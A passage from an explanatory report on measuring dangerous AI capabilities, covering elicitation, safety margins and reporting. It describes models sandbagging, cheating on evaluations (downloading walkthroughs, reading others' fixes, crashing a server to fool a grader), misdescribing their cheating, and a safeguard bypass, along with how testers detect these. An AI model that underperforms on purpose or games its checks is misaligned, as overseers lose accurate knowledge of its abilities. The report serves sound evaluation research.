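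The theorem rests on strong assumptions. It assumes that the model has no memory between questions and always gives the same reply to the same input, with any random seed counted as part of the input. It also assumes that the model detects a difference either fully or not at all, whereas a real model may partly detect one. Mahran proves only that a suitable rule for B exists. To follow it, a real model would need to have information about how the weaker model behaves, be able to compute its replies, and have some reason to imitate it.

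A language model that can copy its prompt can, in Mahran's sense, distinguish every prompt from every other, so it easily meets the theorem's main condition. The result therefore applies widely, but it is little help in judging the risk from any particular model. To solve two different problems, a model must be able to tell them apart, but it also needs much more than that. Cedar is the nearest practical example of an exact imitation, because the investigators found nothing suspicious in its transcripts.

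### Adding noise to the weights

A tester can also change a model by adding small random numbers to its weights. This usually lowers the score, but if the model is sandbagging, the noise may disrupt the sandbagging first. Mahran argues that sandbagging needs a cue, such as a missing password, and a link from the cue to a poor answer. Mahran assumes that a small part of the input or the weights carries the cue or the link, while most of the input and weights support the task, so it takes less noise to disrupt the sandbagging than to disrupt the model's ability to do the task.

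Suppose a model that could score 80% deliberately scores 30%. If the sandbagging stops at a noise level where the model can still score 60%, its score jumps from 30% to 60% and then declines as the noise increases. On a harder task, the same noise might already have limited the model to 30%, so the tester would see no jump.

Mahran makes two predictions that earlier noise experiments did not test. After the jump, the model should answer each question the same way as an honest version with the same noise, not just reach a similar score. The jump should also be smaller on tasks that need more layers of processing, and larger when a smaller share of the input or the weights causes the sandbagging.

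Results so far are uneven. In experiments that Mahran reviews, noise raised scores in all 17 combinations of model and benchmark when the models were instructed to underperform. Jang and colleagues found that moderate noise partly restored their locked model's programming score, but only lowered the score when the cue was absent.

Taylor and colleagues saw a much weaker effect in Cedar and Oak. On tasks where these models were sandbagging, the best score with noise was on average 1.09 times the score without it, compared with 1.04 on tasks where they performed well. For models that were only prompted to underperform, the ratio was typically about 2. This difference would fit Mahran's account if training had spread the sandbagging across more of the weights, but nobody has measured whether it did. Choosing the best of many noisy runs also raises the score somewhat by chance. A large increase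 is therefore a good reason to investigate further, but the lack of one is weak evidence that a model is trying its best.

More selective changes may work better. *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks* reports that switching off certain attention heads, which move information between words, recovered more of the hidden ability and barely reduced performance in the honest condition. The researchers chose the heads whose connections had changed most. A tester working with an unfamiliar model may have no known honest condition for comparison.

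## Can such a procedure overstate what a model can do?

The training that removes sandbagging can also teach a model something new. A tester who attributes the whole gain to hidden ability will then overstate what the model could do before training. Over-elicitation means raising a score by adding ability or answers that the model would not have when the reference user uses it.

If the tester's procedure belongs to B and the grader is sound, the expected score cannot exceed W, the worst-case capability. A reported score is therefore too high only if the tester supplied something the user lacks, the grader accepted a failed attempt as a success, or luck or selective counting raised the result.

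### Drawing out an ability or teaching it

In *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*, Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) want to track how much reasoning a model can do without writing it out where people can read it. One option is to test models on problems they have to answer immediately, but the results could be wrong in either direction. Heavy fine-tuning on such problems might give a model many new abilities, so that its behaviour is "overelicited". With too little fine-tuning, the model might be sandbagging or simply not trying hard. Partly for this reason, Sheffield and colleagues prefer a measure they can calculate from a model's design before training begins. Testers of dangerous capabilities can't do the same, because a model's design does not show whether it can break into a server.

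The size of the gain does not settle the matter. Li and Liu (2026), in *On Distinguishing Capability Elicitation from Capability Creation in Post-Training*, analyse training that rewards good answers while holding the model close to its original behaviour. If the original model gives answer y with probability p(y), the ideal trained model gives it with a probability proportional to

p(y) × e^(R(y)/β),

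where R(y) is the reward and β sets how tightly the training holds the model in place. Suppose a correct answer earns 1, any other answer earns 0, and β is 0.1. The training then multiplies the odds of a correct answer by e^10, or about 22,000. A model that was right once in 10,000 attempts becomes right 69% of the time, although it has learned no new answers. A model that was right once in a trillion attempts is still right only about once in 45 million.

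Li and Liu would count the jump to 69% as elicitation if a user could realistically make enough attempts to get the answer from the untrained model. They call it creation when training lets the model produce something it could not practically produce before, for example by having it copy solutions from a richer source. The distinction depends on how many attempts the user can make, since an ability that appears once in 10,000 attempts looks absent to someone who makes 100. A tester can check whether the ability was already there by running the untrained model many times and looking for even one success. But this check can fail for a sandbagging model, where it is needed most, because such a model may never succeed until training changes it.

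Donoway, Joren and colleagues (2026), in *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors*, measure how much useful information a model absorbs during fine-tuning. Let ℓᵢ be the model's error on example i, in bits, just before it trains on that example, and let L be the finished model's average error on new examples. For n examples, the excess description length is

(ℓ₁ + ℓ₂ + … + ℓₙ) − n × L.

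Suppose two models start with an error of 5 bits per example and finish at 0.5 bits after 1,000 examples. One reaches 0.5 after ten examples, so its excess is 10 × 4.5, or 45 bits. The other improves steadily throughout, so its excess is about 1,000 × 2.25, or 2,250 bits. The second model had far more to learn, even though both have the same first and last scores. A model that memorises random labels gets a value near zero, because nothing it learns helps with new examples. Learning the answer format also adds bits early in training, so the excess is not a clean measure of teaching.

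If the reference user could do the same training, W does not depend on whether that training elicits a skill or teaches it. A thief who teaches a stolen model to write exploits is as dangerous as one who uncovers that skill. But a tester who trains the model on expert demonstrations, or on answers from a stronger model, may be using data the thief cannot get.

The distinction between eliciting a latent ability and teaching a new one is still useful for deciding which users could do the training. Donoway and colleagues point out that someone with few resources may be able to elicit a latent ability with minimal data and computing power, whereas teaching a new one needs more information. The distinction also matters when the concern is a model acting on its own, because nobody will train it first.

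As a check, evaluators can give the same training to a weaker model known to lack the ability, then score both models on tasks the training did not cover. If the weaker model improves just as much, the training probably taught the skill. Taylor and colleagues found that their training also raised the scores of some honest models, which shows why this comparison is needed.

### Answers found instead of worked out

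A model can also get the solution without working it out, either by memorising it in training or by finding it during the test. Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, call the second problem solution contamination. Their organisation, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) at NIST, searched its records of past tests for such cases.

In examples that NIST published in November 2025, GPT-5 downloaded a walkthrough of a hacking challenge and searched it for the hidden string. OpenAI's o3 looked up a newer version of the software it was supposed to repair and read how someone else had fixed the fault. Agents also found a solution string that someone had accidentally left in a configuration file.

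Writing new tasks after a model's training ends prevents memorised answers but not leaks of this kind, so the tester also has to restrict web access and clean the test environment. The *Laguna M.1/XS.2 Technical Report* (2026), from the AI developer Poolside, reports that the official versions of all four agent benchmarks it used were open to leaks through the code's recorded history or web search. Poolside removed the history before running its tests, then used an automated judge and human reviewers to look for remaining cases, and found no significant cheating.

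*Do Agent Benchmarks Measure Capability?* (2026) points out that ordinary searching or caching can be permitted and still replace the problem-solving that the test was meant to measure. It defines the resulting overstatement as the score obtained through such a shortcut minus the score obtained in the intended way. A tester can estimate this difference by closing the shortcut and rerunning the affected tasks.

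### Fooling the grader

In one task from CVE-Bench, a set of tasks about known software vulnerabilities, GPT-4o was supposed to send a server a crafted request that would trap the server in an endless loop. GPT-4o instead sent a stream of random data until the server stopped responding. The grader checked only whether the server had gone down, so it recorded a success. Whether this overstates the danger depends on the attacker's goal. The run is poor evidence that GPT-4o can exploit the vulnerability, but it does show that the model could take that server offline, which is all some attackers would want.

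Hamin and Edelman found that such attacks accounted for successes in at least 4.8% of runs on CAISI's version of CVE-Bench. On two other benchmarks, cheating of any kind accounted for successes in 0.3% of runs. *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?* (2026) shows that cheating could inflate scores much more. Its auditing system, BenchJack, used coding agents to look for flaws in ten popular agent benchmarks. It found 219 flaws and produced exploits that scored almost perfectly on most of the benchmarks without solving a single task. Repeated rounds of attack and repair cut the share of exploitable tasks from nearly 100% to under 10% on four benchmarks.

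Models do try such things without prompting. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, a 2026 analysis by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), every model tested attempted to cheat on hacking tasks. The rates ranged from 7.8% of runs for Claude Mythos Preview to 14.1% for GPT-5.4, according to The Decoder. These rates count attempts, many of which fail. AISI reads the transcripts behind its published capability results, and to its knowledge no undetected cheating has inflated those results.

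Asking a model about its cheating is a poor substitute for reading the transcripts. When AISI asked models about their cheating, they said it was wrong less than half the time. Instructions do little to prevent cheating either. *BAITBENCH* (2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine learning tasks and judged that seven frontier agents cheated in 57.1% of runs. Prompts that stressed valid results lowered that rate by only 6.2 percentage points.

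NIST warns that spot checks may miss rare cheating. If 0.3% of runs contain a false success, a reviewer who reads 100 randomly chosen runs has a 74% chance of seeing none. Reading every success on the tasks that matter most is more efficient, because only successes can inflate the score. A tester can also include a few tasks that have no legitimate solution, so that any recorded success on them must be false.

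In METR's review of GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an automated monitor flagged 27 of 385 runs, and staff confirmed 14 as cheating. Scoring those 14 runs (4% of the total) as failures lowered the estimated time horizon from about 3 hours 48 minutes to 2 hours 45 minutes.

Discarding such runs can ruin the measurement. When METR did this for GPT-5.6 Sol, it had no data left for several informative long tasks, and the 95% confidence interval for the time horizon ran from 13 to 11,400 hours. Scoring the runs as failures may understate the model's ability, since it might have solved some of those tasks honestly if the shortcut had been closed.

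### Guesses, excuses and helpers

A model given many attempts can pass a test by guessing. The best protection is an answer that is too hard to guess, such as a random string of eight letters, which has about 209 billion possibilities. In CAISI's records, agents often tried to guess the hidden strings in Cybench by combining words from the task description, but they never succeeded. If a test has to use multiple choice, the tester can compare the model's score with the score expected from random guessing in the same number of attempts.

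If reviewers excuse failures as spurious but don't examine successes with the same care, the score rises even when each excuse is reasonable. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 tasks. Reviewers who read only the failures and drop eight broken tasks get 40 out of 92, or 43%. If they had also checked the successes and dropped four dubious ones, the score would be 36 out of 88, or 41%. Reviewers can avoid this bias by judging whether a task is broken before they know how the model did on it.

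If a helper does the hard part of the task, the score overstates what the model can do, just as it does when the model is trained on data the user lacks. To check whether the helper is inflating the score, the tester can give the same help to a weaker model or have the helper attempt the task alone.

### Picking the best setup

As in the earlier example of 20 prompts, a tester can do everything right on each run and still overstate the result by choosing the best of several setups. Suppose 20 setups each have a true success rate of 30%, and the tester runs each on its own 50 tasks. The standard error of each score is

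√(0.3 × 0.7 / 50), or about 6.5 percentage points.

The largest of 20 independent, normally distributed values is on average 1.87 standard errors above the mean. The expected best score is therefore 30 + 1.87 × 6.5, or about 42%, and the extra 12 points are due entirely to chance.

Running the winning setup on 50 fresh tasks removes the error and brings the expected score back to 30%. Larger tests also reduce the error, but only slowly. With 500 tasks per setup, the expected best score is still about 34%, and getting the error below one point would take about 7,300 tasks per setup.

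Using the same tasks for every setup reduces the error, because an easy set of tasks helps all the setups alike. *Sharp Bounds on the Winner's Bias under Independent and Nonnegatively Correlated Noise* (2026) explains that shared luck cancels out of the score differences that decide the winner. If the scores in the example had a correlation of 0.5, the expected best score would be about 39% instead of 42%.

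The same error affects public rankings, where each entry is a model together with its scaffold. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (2026), in *SOTA or Luck?*, split the tasks of 14 benchmarks in half, ranked the entries on one half and rescored them on the other. On average, the top entry's score was off by 2.38 percentage points. For cases where fresh tasks are scarce, they devised a correction that draws many random samples of the existing tasks, measures how far the winner's score on each sample exceeds its score on the full set, and scales the average excess to the size of the full test. This cut the error to 0.73 points.

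On SWE-bench Verified, which has 500 tasks and 173 entries, the correction lowered the top score from 79.2% to 78.3%. This small drop was still larger than 7 of the 13 increases in the benchmark's top score during 2025.

However, if a tester reports only the rerun, readers cannot see that there were 20 setups or how far the winner's score fell. If the setups really differ, the winner may not be the best one, so the rerun can understate what the best one would do. The rerun is also less precise than a test that uses all 100 tasks. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) reduces this loss of precision by fixing a shortlist of setups and then splitting a separate pool of tasks many times. In each split, one part determines how much weight each setup gets and the other part provides the score.

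The most serious loss for a safety test is the record of which tasks the other 19 setups solved. If all 20 setups solve the same 30% of tasks, trying them all gains nothing. If each has an independent 30% chance of solving each task, together they will solve about 99.9% of tasks. A user who can try all 20 and recognise a success would then do far better than either 30% or 42%.

METR did a similar calculation for a "composite" agent that matches the best-performing agent on each task, and got a time horizon of about 10 hours. It warned that this method picks whichever agent was luckiest, and that no real composite could come close to that result with one attempt per task. The tester therefore needs to report the search results task by task, alongside the rerun.

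### Which error costs more?

A simple argument favors overestimating a model's capabilities when the possible harm is severe. Let C be the loss from restricting a model and H the loss if a dangerous one goes unrestricted. Restriction is worthwhile whenever the probability that the model is dangerous exceeds C/H, which is 1% if H is 100 times C. A tester who is unsure whether a success was genuine should therefore be slow to dismiss it.

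An inflated score can still support the claim that a model is safe, provided it falls below the danger level. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR found that the time horizon rose to about 5 hours 15 minutes when it counted every successful cheat as legitimate and also removed the seven tasks it considered faulty. METR judged that even this was "far from concerning", so the disputed runs could not change its conclusion. Upward errors are a problem when the claim is that a model is dangerous, because they may account for all of the evidence.

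Google DeepMind is more sceptical about aiming high. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) considers putting more effort into elicitation than a threat actor would, and calls this "likely too conservative and not a good use of effort for improving safety". The company does not specify how much effort is right. Its objection concerns the tester's time, but restrictions also burden other people. Each time a faulty test flags a model, for example, security researchers may lose a tool for finding flaws, and biologists may get refusals to harmless questions.

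Inflated scores also make true warnings less informative. Suppose one model in ten is dangerous, and a test flags 90% of the dangerous models and 10% of the harmless ones. A flagged model then has a 50% chance of being dangerous. If leaked answers and faulty graders raise the share of harmless models flagged to 40%, that chance falls to 20%. A government that acts only when the chance is above one in three would then ignore the flag even when the model was dangerous, so overstatement can lead to the same harm as understatement.

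An accidental overstatement does not make up for weak elicitation. Leaked answers may raise a model's score on old hacking puzzles by 20 points while a poor scaffold prevents it from showing that it can attack a new target. Nobody can know whether the two errors cancel, and the errors will differ between models. A tester who wants to err on the high side can first remove the false successes, then add an allowance and report its size.

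## How much effort is enough, and what margin should be added?

A tester can always try one more prompt, scaffold or round of training, so someone has to decide when to stop. Under METR's rule about the five most important causes of failure, that decision depends only on the test runs. Most developers instead consider a reference user who might misuse the model, and aim to put in at least as much effort as that user would. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, for example, asks for the score a model would reach after about as much fine-tuning, prompting and extra computation as a motivated bad actor would apply. Google DeepMind adds that the score can always be improved further, and calls the right amount of effort an "open question".

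### Comparing testers with attackers

Redwood Research judges whether a red team has done enough by comparing its labour and skill with those of the attackers it stands in for. Suppose five testers work on a model for four weeks, or 800 hours in total. The developer is worried about three criminals who might work on it for a year, or about 6,000 hours. To match the criminals, the testers have to achieve 7.5 times as much per hour. This is possible, since the testers have a helpful-only model and don't need to hide, but the developer has to argue that they are that much more productive.

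The number of attackers matters too. Redwood Research's red team of 100 contractors is probably larger than the entire pool of lone-wolf terrorists. If 1,000 people each have a 0.1% chance of finding a procedure that works, there is a 63% chance that at least one will succeed, but a single equally skilled tester will almost certainly find nothing.

Even an exact match leaves a lot to luck. Suppose testers and attackers are equally skilled, and every hour of work has the same small chance of turning up a procedure that works. Let r be the attackers' hours divided by the testers' hours. The chance that the testers find nothing and the attackers then succeed depends on how hard the procedure is to find, but it is never more than

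r / (1 + r)^(1 + 1/r).

With equal effort, this is 25%. It falls to 3.5% if the testers work ten times as long as the attackers, and rises to 72% if the attackers work ten times as long as the testers. Google DeepMind thinks exceeding the attacker's effort is likely too conservative, but a developer that only matches it has to cover the remaining risk in some other way, such as a safety margin.

Developers' published policies give few details of this comparison. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) rates them on whether they justify that their elicitation matches what potential attackers could do, and gives one company 75%. The company's framework names techniques such as fine-tuning and multi-agent setups, and says that testers should extrapolate from their own resources to those of the actors in each threat model. It lost marks because it does not specify those actors'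 assumed resources or how much computation testers should use for fine-tuning.

Evaluators can avoid estimating the attacker's skill by using the best methods known to anyone. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (2024), which sets out how a developer might argue that a model is incapable of serious cyberattacks, treats this as the most demanding standard. To meet it, evaluators could monitor benchmark leaderboards, code-sharing sites and new papers for techniques that work on similar models, though they would still miss any that attackers keep secret.

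### When the attackers include everyone

The comparison doesn't hold for a model with published weights, because the whole research community can then work on it. Redwood Research has a partial answer for models that stay on the developer's servers. Lone-wolf terrorists depend on the scaffolds and fine-tuning methods that researchers publish, and the red team can read the same publications. The red team therefore doesn't have to outdo the research community, as long as it repeats the test when methods improve. If a new method makes the model dangerous, the developer can restrict access.

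Retesting helps little once the weights are public, because the developer can't recall the copies. The reference user's options, B, then include methods not yet invented. The tester can't try those before release, however much effort they spend, so they need to forecast how far methods will improve.

### Scores that rise with the budget

If a model's score is still rising when the budget runs out, the test stopped too early. The tester can plot score against budget without extra runs by giving every run the largest budget and recording when each success occurs.

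AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with the security company Irregular on models released up to November 2025. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt on its private hacking tasks, and Irregular allowed 1,000 turns. Newer models performed better with budgets 10 to 50 times larger than typical tests allow, while older models gained less. Models solved about 8% of AISI's tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens.

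Each doubling of the budget added about the same number of percentage points. If b₀ is the starting budget and g the gain per doubling, the score at budget b is roughly

S(b) = S(b₀) + g × log₂(b/b₀).

AISI gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens and might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times, so g is about 5.4 points per doubling. If the pattern held, the model would reach about 35% with 100 million tokens. But extrapolating past the largest tested budget is risky, as it is with attempts, because several curves can fit the data already collected.

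Attackers can easily afford such budgets. At AISI's 50-million-token limit, the average run cost about $10 and the most expensive cost less than $60. A tester therefore cannot justify a much lower limit by arguing that the reference user couldn't afford more. The tester pays more than the attacker, because running 100 tasks ten times each would cost about $10,000.

Long attacks show the same pattern. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* tested seven models, released between August 2024 and February 2026, on a 32-step attack through a simulated corporate network and a 7-step attack through a simulated industrial control system. Raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, without reaching a plateau. The operator needed no particular technical skill to get this gain, so even a novice's B should include it.

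A human expert needs about 20 hours for the corporate attack, which AISI calls "The Last Ones". The Decoder reports that no model AISI tested completed it with fewer than 30 million tokens. A tester who limited each run to 10 million would have seen only failures, however many runs they tried. Fixed limits are still common because they keep tests affordable and comparable. *AgentCyberRange* (2026), another test of attacks on realistic networks, stops agents after two hours, or after 150 steps on web tasks and 500 on attacks that spread through internal machines. AISI uses 2.5 million tokens when it estimates time horizons, and calls that limit relatively low. It thinks performance on its cyber range would probably keep improving beyond 100 million.

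Longer tasks need disproportionately more tokens. According to The Decoder, AISI found a power law across 289 software and hacking tasks, in which an agent needs thousands of tokens for a task that takes a person a minute, millions for an hour's work and billions for a week's. On those rough figures, doubling a task's length about triples the tokens it needs. A fixed token limit therefore cuts off the hardest tasks first, and these are often the ones that matter most for safety.

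A test's budget can cover computing and data as well as tokens. Induction Labs' FrontierML benchmark, published in October 2026, gives an agent 12 hours for each of 21 long tasks, with $10, $50 or $200 to spend on computing and data. EconoTimes' *Larger Budgets Lift Scores for Some AI Models* reports that raising the budget from $10 to $50 lifted the score of Claude Opus 5.5 from 45.4 to 52.4, and that $200 lifted it to 58.8. The model gained about 3 points per doubling of the budget over both intervals, so its gains had not begun to level off. Kimi K3.1 Pro rose from 25.5 with $10 to 29.6 with $200, or about 1 point per doubling.

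A tester who stopped at $10 would have missed 13.4 points for Opus and 4.1 for Kimi, so a single margin for all models would be too small for some or too large for others. Even the $200 score may understate what a person with $200 could achieve, because the agents could not hire anyone to help.

### What a plateau shows

Some curves flatten. AISI found that GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, kept pace with Claude Opus 4.6 on The Last Ones up to step 11, then stalled. Older models such as GPT-4o levelled off early. A plateau is evidence that more tokens won't help that model much with that scaffold and those prompts. It doesn't show what would happen if a person supplied a hint at step 11 or fine-tuned the model on that kind of step.

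The scaffold can cause a plateau. In its 50-million-token experiment, AISI gave models a compaction tool, which let them keep track of more of their earlier work within a limited context window. Without one, a model may stop making progress only because it has lost track of that work. AISI could not say precisely how much of the gain came from the scaffold and how much from the model.

A curve can also look flat because the tester has too few runs. Suppose 60 of 100 runs have not succeeded by 50 million tokens, and none of them succeeds by 100 million. At 95% confidence, the chance of such a run succeeding during that doubling could still be almost 5%, so the overall score might be rising by up to 3 points per doubling. If that rate continued, a tenfold increase in tokens would add about 10 points.

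Scores may level off with larger token budgets more often outside hacking. AISI notes that METR's results suggest scores on some software engineering tasks stop rising at high token budgets. When METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 from 8 million to 32 million tokens, the model's time horizon barely changed. The case for very large budgets is therefore strongest in hacking.

Irregular proposes choosing a budget by cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. This cost is high when the budget is too small for the model to succeed, falls as successes appear, and rises again when the extra tokens mostly prolong runs that will fail anyway. AISI suggests looking for the budget where cost per success is lowest, which is a good guide to what an attacker with many targets would do. But suppose runs with a small budget cost $2 and succeed 10%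 of the time, or $20 per success, while runs with a large budget cost $10 and succeed 25% of the time, or $40 per success. An attacker who needs to enter one particular network, and can do so only in a long run, will pay for long runs, so a tester who stops at the budget with the lowest cost per success will miss that attack.

### Setting a margin

When the budget runs out before the curve flattens, the tester can add an allowance for what the test missed. Let T be the score at which the developer would consider the model dangerous and m the safety margin. The developer then treats the model as dangerous if

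measured score + m ≥ T.

This is the same as setting a warning threshold at T − m and comparing the measured score with that.

In this invented example, T is 40% on a set of 200 hacking tasks. The tester uses 10 million tokens per attempt and measures 25%. The reference user could use 40 million, and the score has been rising by 4 points per doubling, so the tester adds 8 points for the two extra doublings. The tester adds another 5 points for chance, at 95% confidence. On earlier models, better scaffolds and prompts added about 1 point a month, and the next test is six months away.

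| | 10 million tokens, retest in six months | 40 million tokens, retest in six months | 40 million tokens, retest in three months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measured score | 25% | 31% | 31% |
| Allowance for the user's larger budget | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Allowance for chance | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Allowance for better methods | 6 | 6 | 3 |
| Total | 44% | 42% | 39% |

Based on the measured score alone, the developer would release the model without extra safeguards. With the margin, the total is above the 40% threshold, so the developer would add safeguards or wait. The larger test replaces an allowance of 8 points with a measured gain of 6, which is not quite enough to change the decision. Promising to retest in three months brings the total below the threshold.

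That last step works only if the developer can still restrict the model after the retest. If the developer publishes the weights and wants to cover two years of better methods, the allowance for those methods becomes 24 points and the total becomes 60%.

Adding the allowances is cautious, because the test is unlikely to fall short in every way at once. But the total leaves out anything the tester didn't think of, such as fine-tuning by a user who has the weights. It also gives little protection against sandbagging. Redwood Research accepts that training may not fully remove a model's underperformance, provided the safety margin covers what remains. But a model that hides an ability completely may score 0%, and the tester can't estimate its real level by adding 19 points.

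In 2026, Anthropic and METR disagreed about whether Anthropic's models had crossed one of its early warning thresholds. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) found it plausible that the models Anthropic had in mid-July had already done so, but agreed that catastrophic risk from them was low. These judgements are compatible because a developer sets a warning threshold below the level at which it expects serious harm. Crossing the threshold should prompt closer study and stronger precautions before models reach that level.

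Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) also updated the company's thresholds for the automation of AI research and for new biological and chemical weapons. When a threshold moves, the old margin no longer applies, even if the model and its scores stay the same. Anthropic lists the possibility that relevant capabilities change suddenly with scale as a limitation of its analysis. A margin based on steady past gains would not cover such a jump.

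### When to test again

The margin also determines how long a test result remains valid. In the example, the 40-million-token test leaves a margin of 4 points below the threshold after the allowance for chance. If better methods raise scores by 1 point a month, that margin lasts four months. If running a new test and adding safeguards takes six weeks, the developer has to start within about two and a half months.

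A fixed testing schedule isn't enough if someone publishes a much better scaffold the week after a test, which is one reason to watch leaderboards and new papers, as the safety case template suggests. A developer also needs to retest when it changes the weights, because an allowance for better scaffolds isn't meant to cover that kind of change. The Decoder reports that one version of Claude Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones in only 3 of 10 attempts, but a newer version became the first model to clear all of AISI's attack simulations.

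Tests tied to a public release can also come too late for models that a company already uses internally. METR (2026) ran a broad risk assessment of companies and concluded that, for misalignment risks, repeating such assessments periodically looked much more promising than assessing a single model at its public release.

### Checking a margin against later results

Most margins rest on judgement, but a tester can check one later. At release, the tester records the model's score and the margin, and keeps the tasks private. A year later, another team runs the same model on the same tasks with the best methods users have found since. If the new score exceeds the old one by more than the margin, the margin was too small.

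Suppose testers do this for ten models and find gains of 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 7, 9 and 16 points. The average is 6, but a 6-point margin would have been too small for three of the models. A 16-point margin would have covered all ten, but if the next model is like the others, there is a 1 in 11 chance that its gain will be the largest yet.

A margin based on old models may be too small for new ones, because AISI found that newer models gain more than older ones from large token budgets. Some past gains have also been too large for any reasonable margin to cover. Project Naptime's scaffold, for example, added 66 points to GPT-4 Turbo's score on buffer overflows. A developer that added 66 points to every score would restrict almost every model, so it would have been better to use a stronger scaffold in the first test.

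Such comparisons need access to old models, which developers often retire. The later team also has to check that solutions to the test tasks have not appeared online. And the most relevant users may not share what they find, since a criminal has good reason to keep a better procedure secret. The gains that testers can observe are therefore a lower bound on the gains users have achieved.

Public use provides a cruder check. In March 2026, when METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's report on the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6, the public had been using the model for weeks and no dramatic new abilities had appeared. METR said it would have been less confident without that experience. Weeks of ordinary use are reassuring about abilities that many people would notice, such as automating a whole field of research, but much less so about what a small group could do in secret.

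A correct conclusion does not show that the original evidence was good enough. In May, METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's claim that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from Opus 4.6 or weaker models automating research and development. The claim drew on the survey of Anthropic's staff, and METR objected to the survey's small sample, framing and coarse answer options. Anthropic had also counted one missing answer as a "no", and its argument left out the possibility that AI would greatly speed up research before fully automating it. METR would probably have disagreed with the claim on that evidence alone, but it agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key field.

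For validating a margin, this is one case of a model that turned out to be safe. It doesn't show that the same kind of survey would have identified a dangerous model. Testing that would require applying the procedure to a model known to have the ability in question, as researchers did with password-locked models.

### What an outside reviewer could conclude

METR's reviews also show how much a review depends on what the reviewer can see. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment. The review was relatively lightweight and relied solely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but made no redactions, and METR did not change its conclusions during the publication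 process.

Jurkovic and colleagues agreed, as their best guess, that the risk was low, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited. They put less weight on Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. The conclusion therefore depends on how much ability Anthropic's tests failed to draw out, which the reviewers could not measure from a written report. Anthropic acknowledges that its models might be better at acting covertly than it believes.

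METR had much better access for its November review of automated research, including a private version of the risk report and extensive unpublished data. Readers could not see most of the evidence METR had found most informative, because Anthropic redacted it from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published alongside the review, to protect information that could help competitors. METR could still publish its overall conclusions about risk. The assessment adds that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations were very uncertain about how to combine it.

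*Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) argues that companies' claims about the risk of losing control of AI are too imprecise for outsiders to verify or disprove. Safety margins have the same problem. A reader can learn from these reviews that METR considered the risk low and the early warning threshold close or already crossed. The reader would need the scores and budgets behind that judgement to work out how many more tokens, or how many months of better methods, would make a model dangerous.

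## What would such an evaluation have to report?

Suppose a developer claims that no small criminal group could get its model to reach 40% on a set of hacking tasks. In our notation, the claim is that W(M, Q, B) is below 40%. To check this, a reader needs to know what kind of group the testers assumed, how hard they searched for ways such a group could raise the score, and how they inferred a limit on W from the score they measured. The table lists what the testers would have to report and the question each item answers.

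| What the testers report | The reader's question |
|---|---|
| Reference user's skill, money, time and access | Whose worst case is this? |
| Exact model version, its safeguards and the testers' access | Is this the model people will use, and could the testers do everything the user could? |
| Every method tried, including failures, and the hours spent | How thorough was the search? |
| Tokens and money, per attempt and in total | Could the user afford more? |
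| Scores at several budgets | Was the score still rising? |
| Number of attempts and the rule for success | What does the percentage count? |
| Each intervention: when, why and by whom | How much of the work did the model do? |
| Runs excluded, repaired or repeated | Would other choices have changed the score? |
| Checks for sandbagging | Was the model trying? |
| Checks for over-elicitation | Did the testers add anything the user would not have? |
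| Safety margin and its basis | How much better might the user do? |

An evaluation has to report which version of the model was tested, because developers change a model many times before release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) explains that, until recently, outside evaluators often tested only the final version, shortly before release. The evaluation also has to report what access the testers had. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that outside evaluators often get limited access, information and time. A reader who knows that the testers had ten days and no fine-tuning access can give less weight to a low score.

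Testers need to report the budget per attempt as well as the total, because 100 million tokens could cover one long attempt or a hundred short ones, and the short ones may all fail at a long task.

The rule for counting a task as solved can change the result even more. With ten attempts at each task, a model that succeeds 20% of the time would score 89% if one success is enough and almost 0% if all ten attempts have to succeed.

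Excluded runs usually matter less, and a reader who knows how many there were can work out the most they could have changed the score. If testers discard 12 of 200 runs after server crashes and 60 of the other 188 succeed, the score is 32%. With all 200 runs completed, it would have been between 30% and 36%.

The record of interventions has to cover help from software as well as from people. Riegler and colleagues planted nine security flaws in a small program and built a scaffold around a very small language model to look for them. The whole system found all nine. When they removed the hand-written search patterns and test inputs, the model pointed to the right lines for two flaws, and none of the inputs it wrote triggered a flaw. Reporting only "nine out of nine" would credit the model with work done almost entirely by conventional software. An early version of the system had also scored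 100%, because it was reading the names of the flaws from comments in the program.

A decision-maker also needs to know what other models can do under the same procedure. In June 2026 a US export-control directive suspended foreign nationals' access to two of Anthropic's models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic disabled both for all customers to comply. As Anthropic understood it, the trigger was a bypass of the models' safeguards that was essentially asking a model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic replied that other public models could find the same flaws without a bypass. Riegler and colleagues point out that nobody had a shared way to measure how much the method added. The government lifted the directive on June 30, after its researchers tested the safeguards.

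### A specimen report

The example below is for an invented model, Larch 3. The developer will add safeguards if it concludes that the reference user could reach 40%.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
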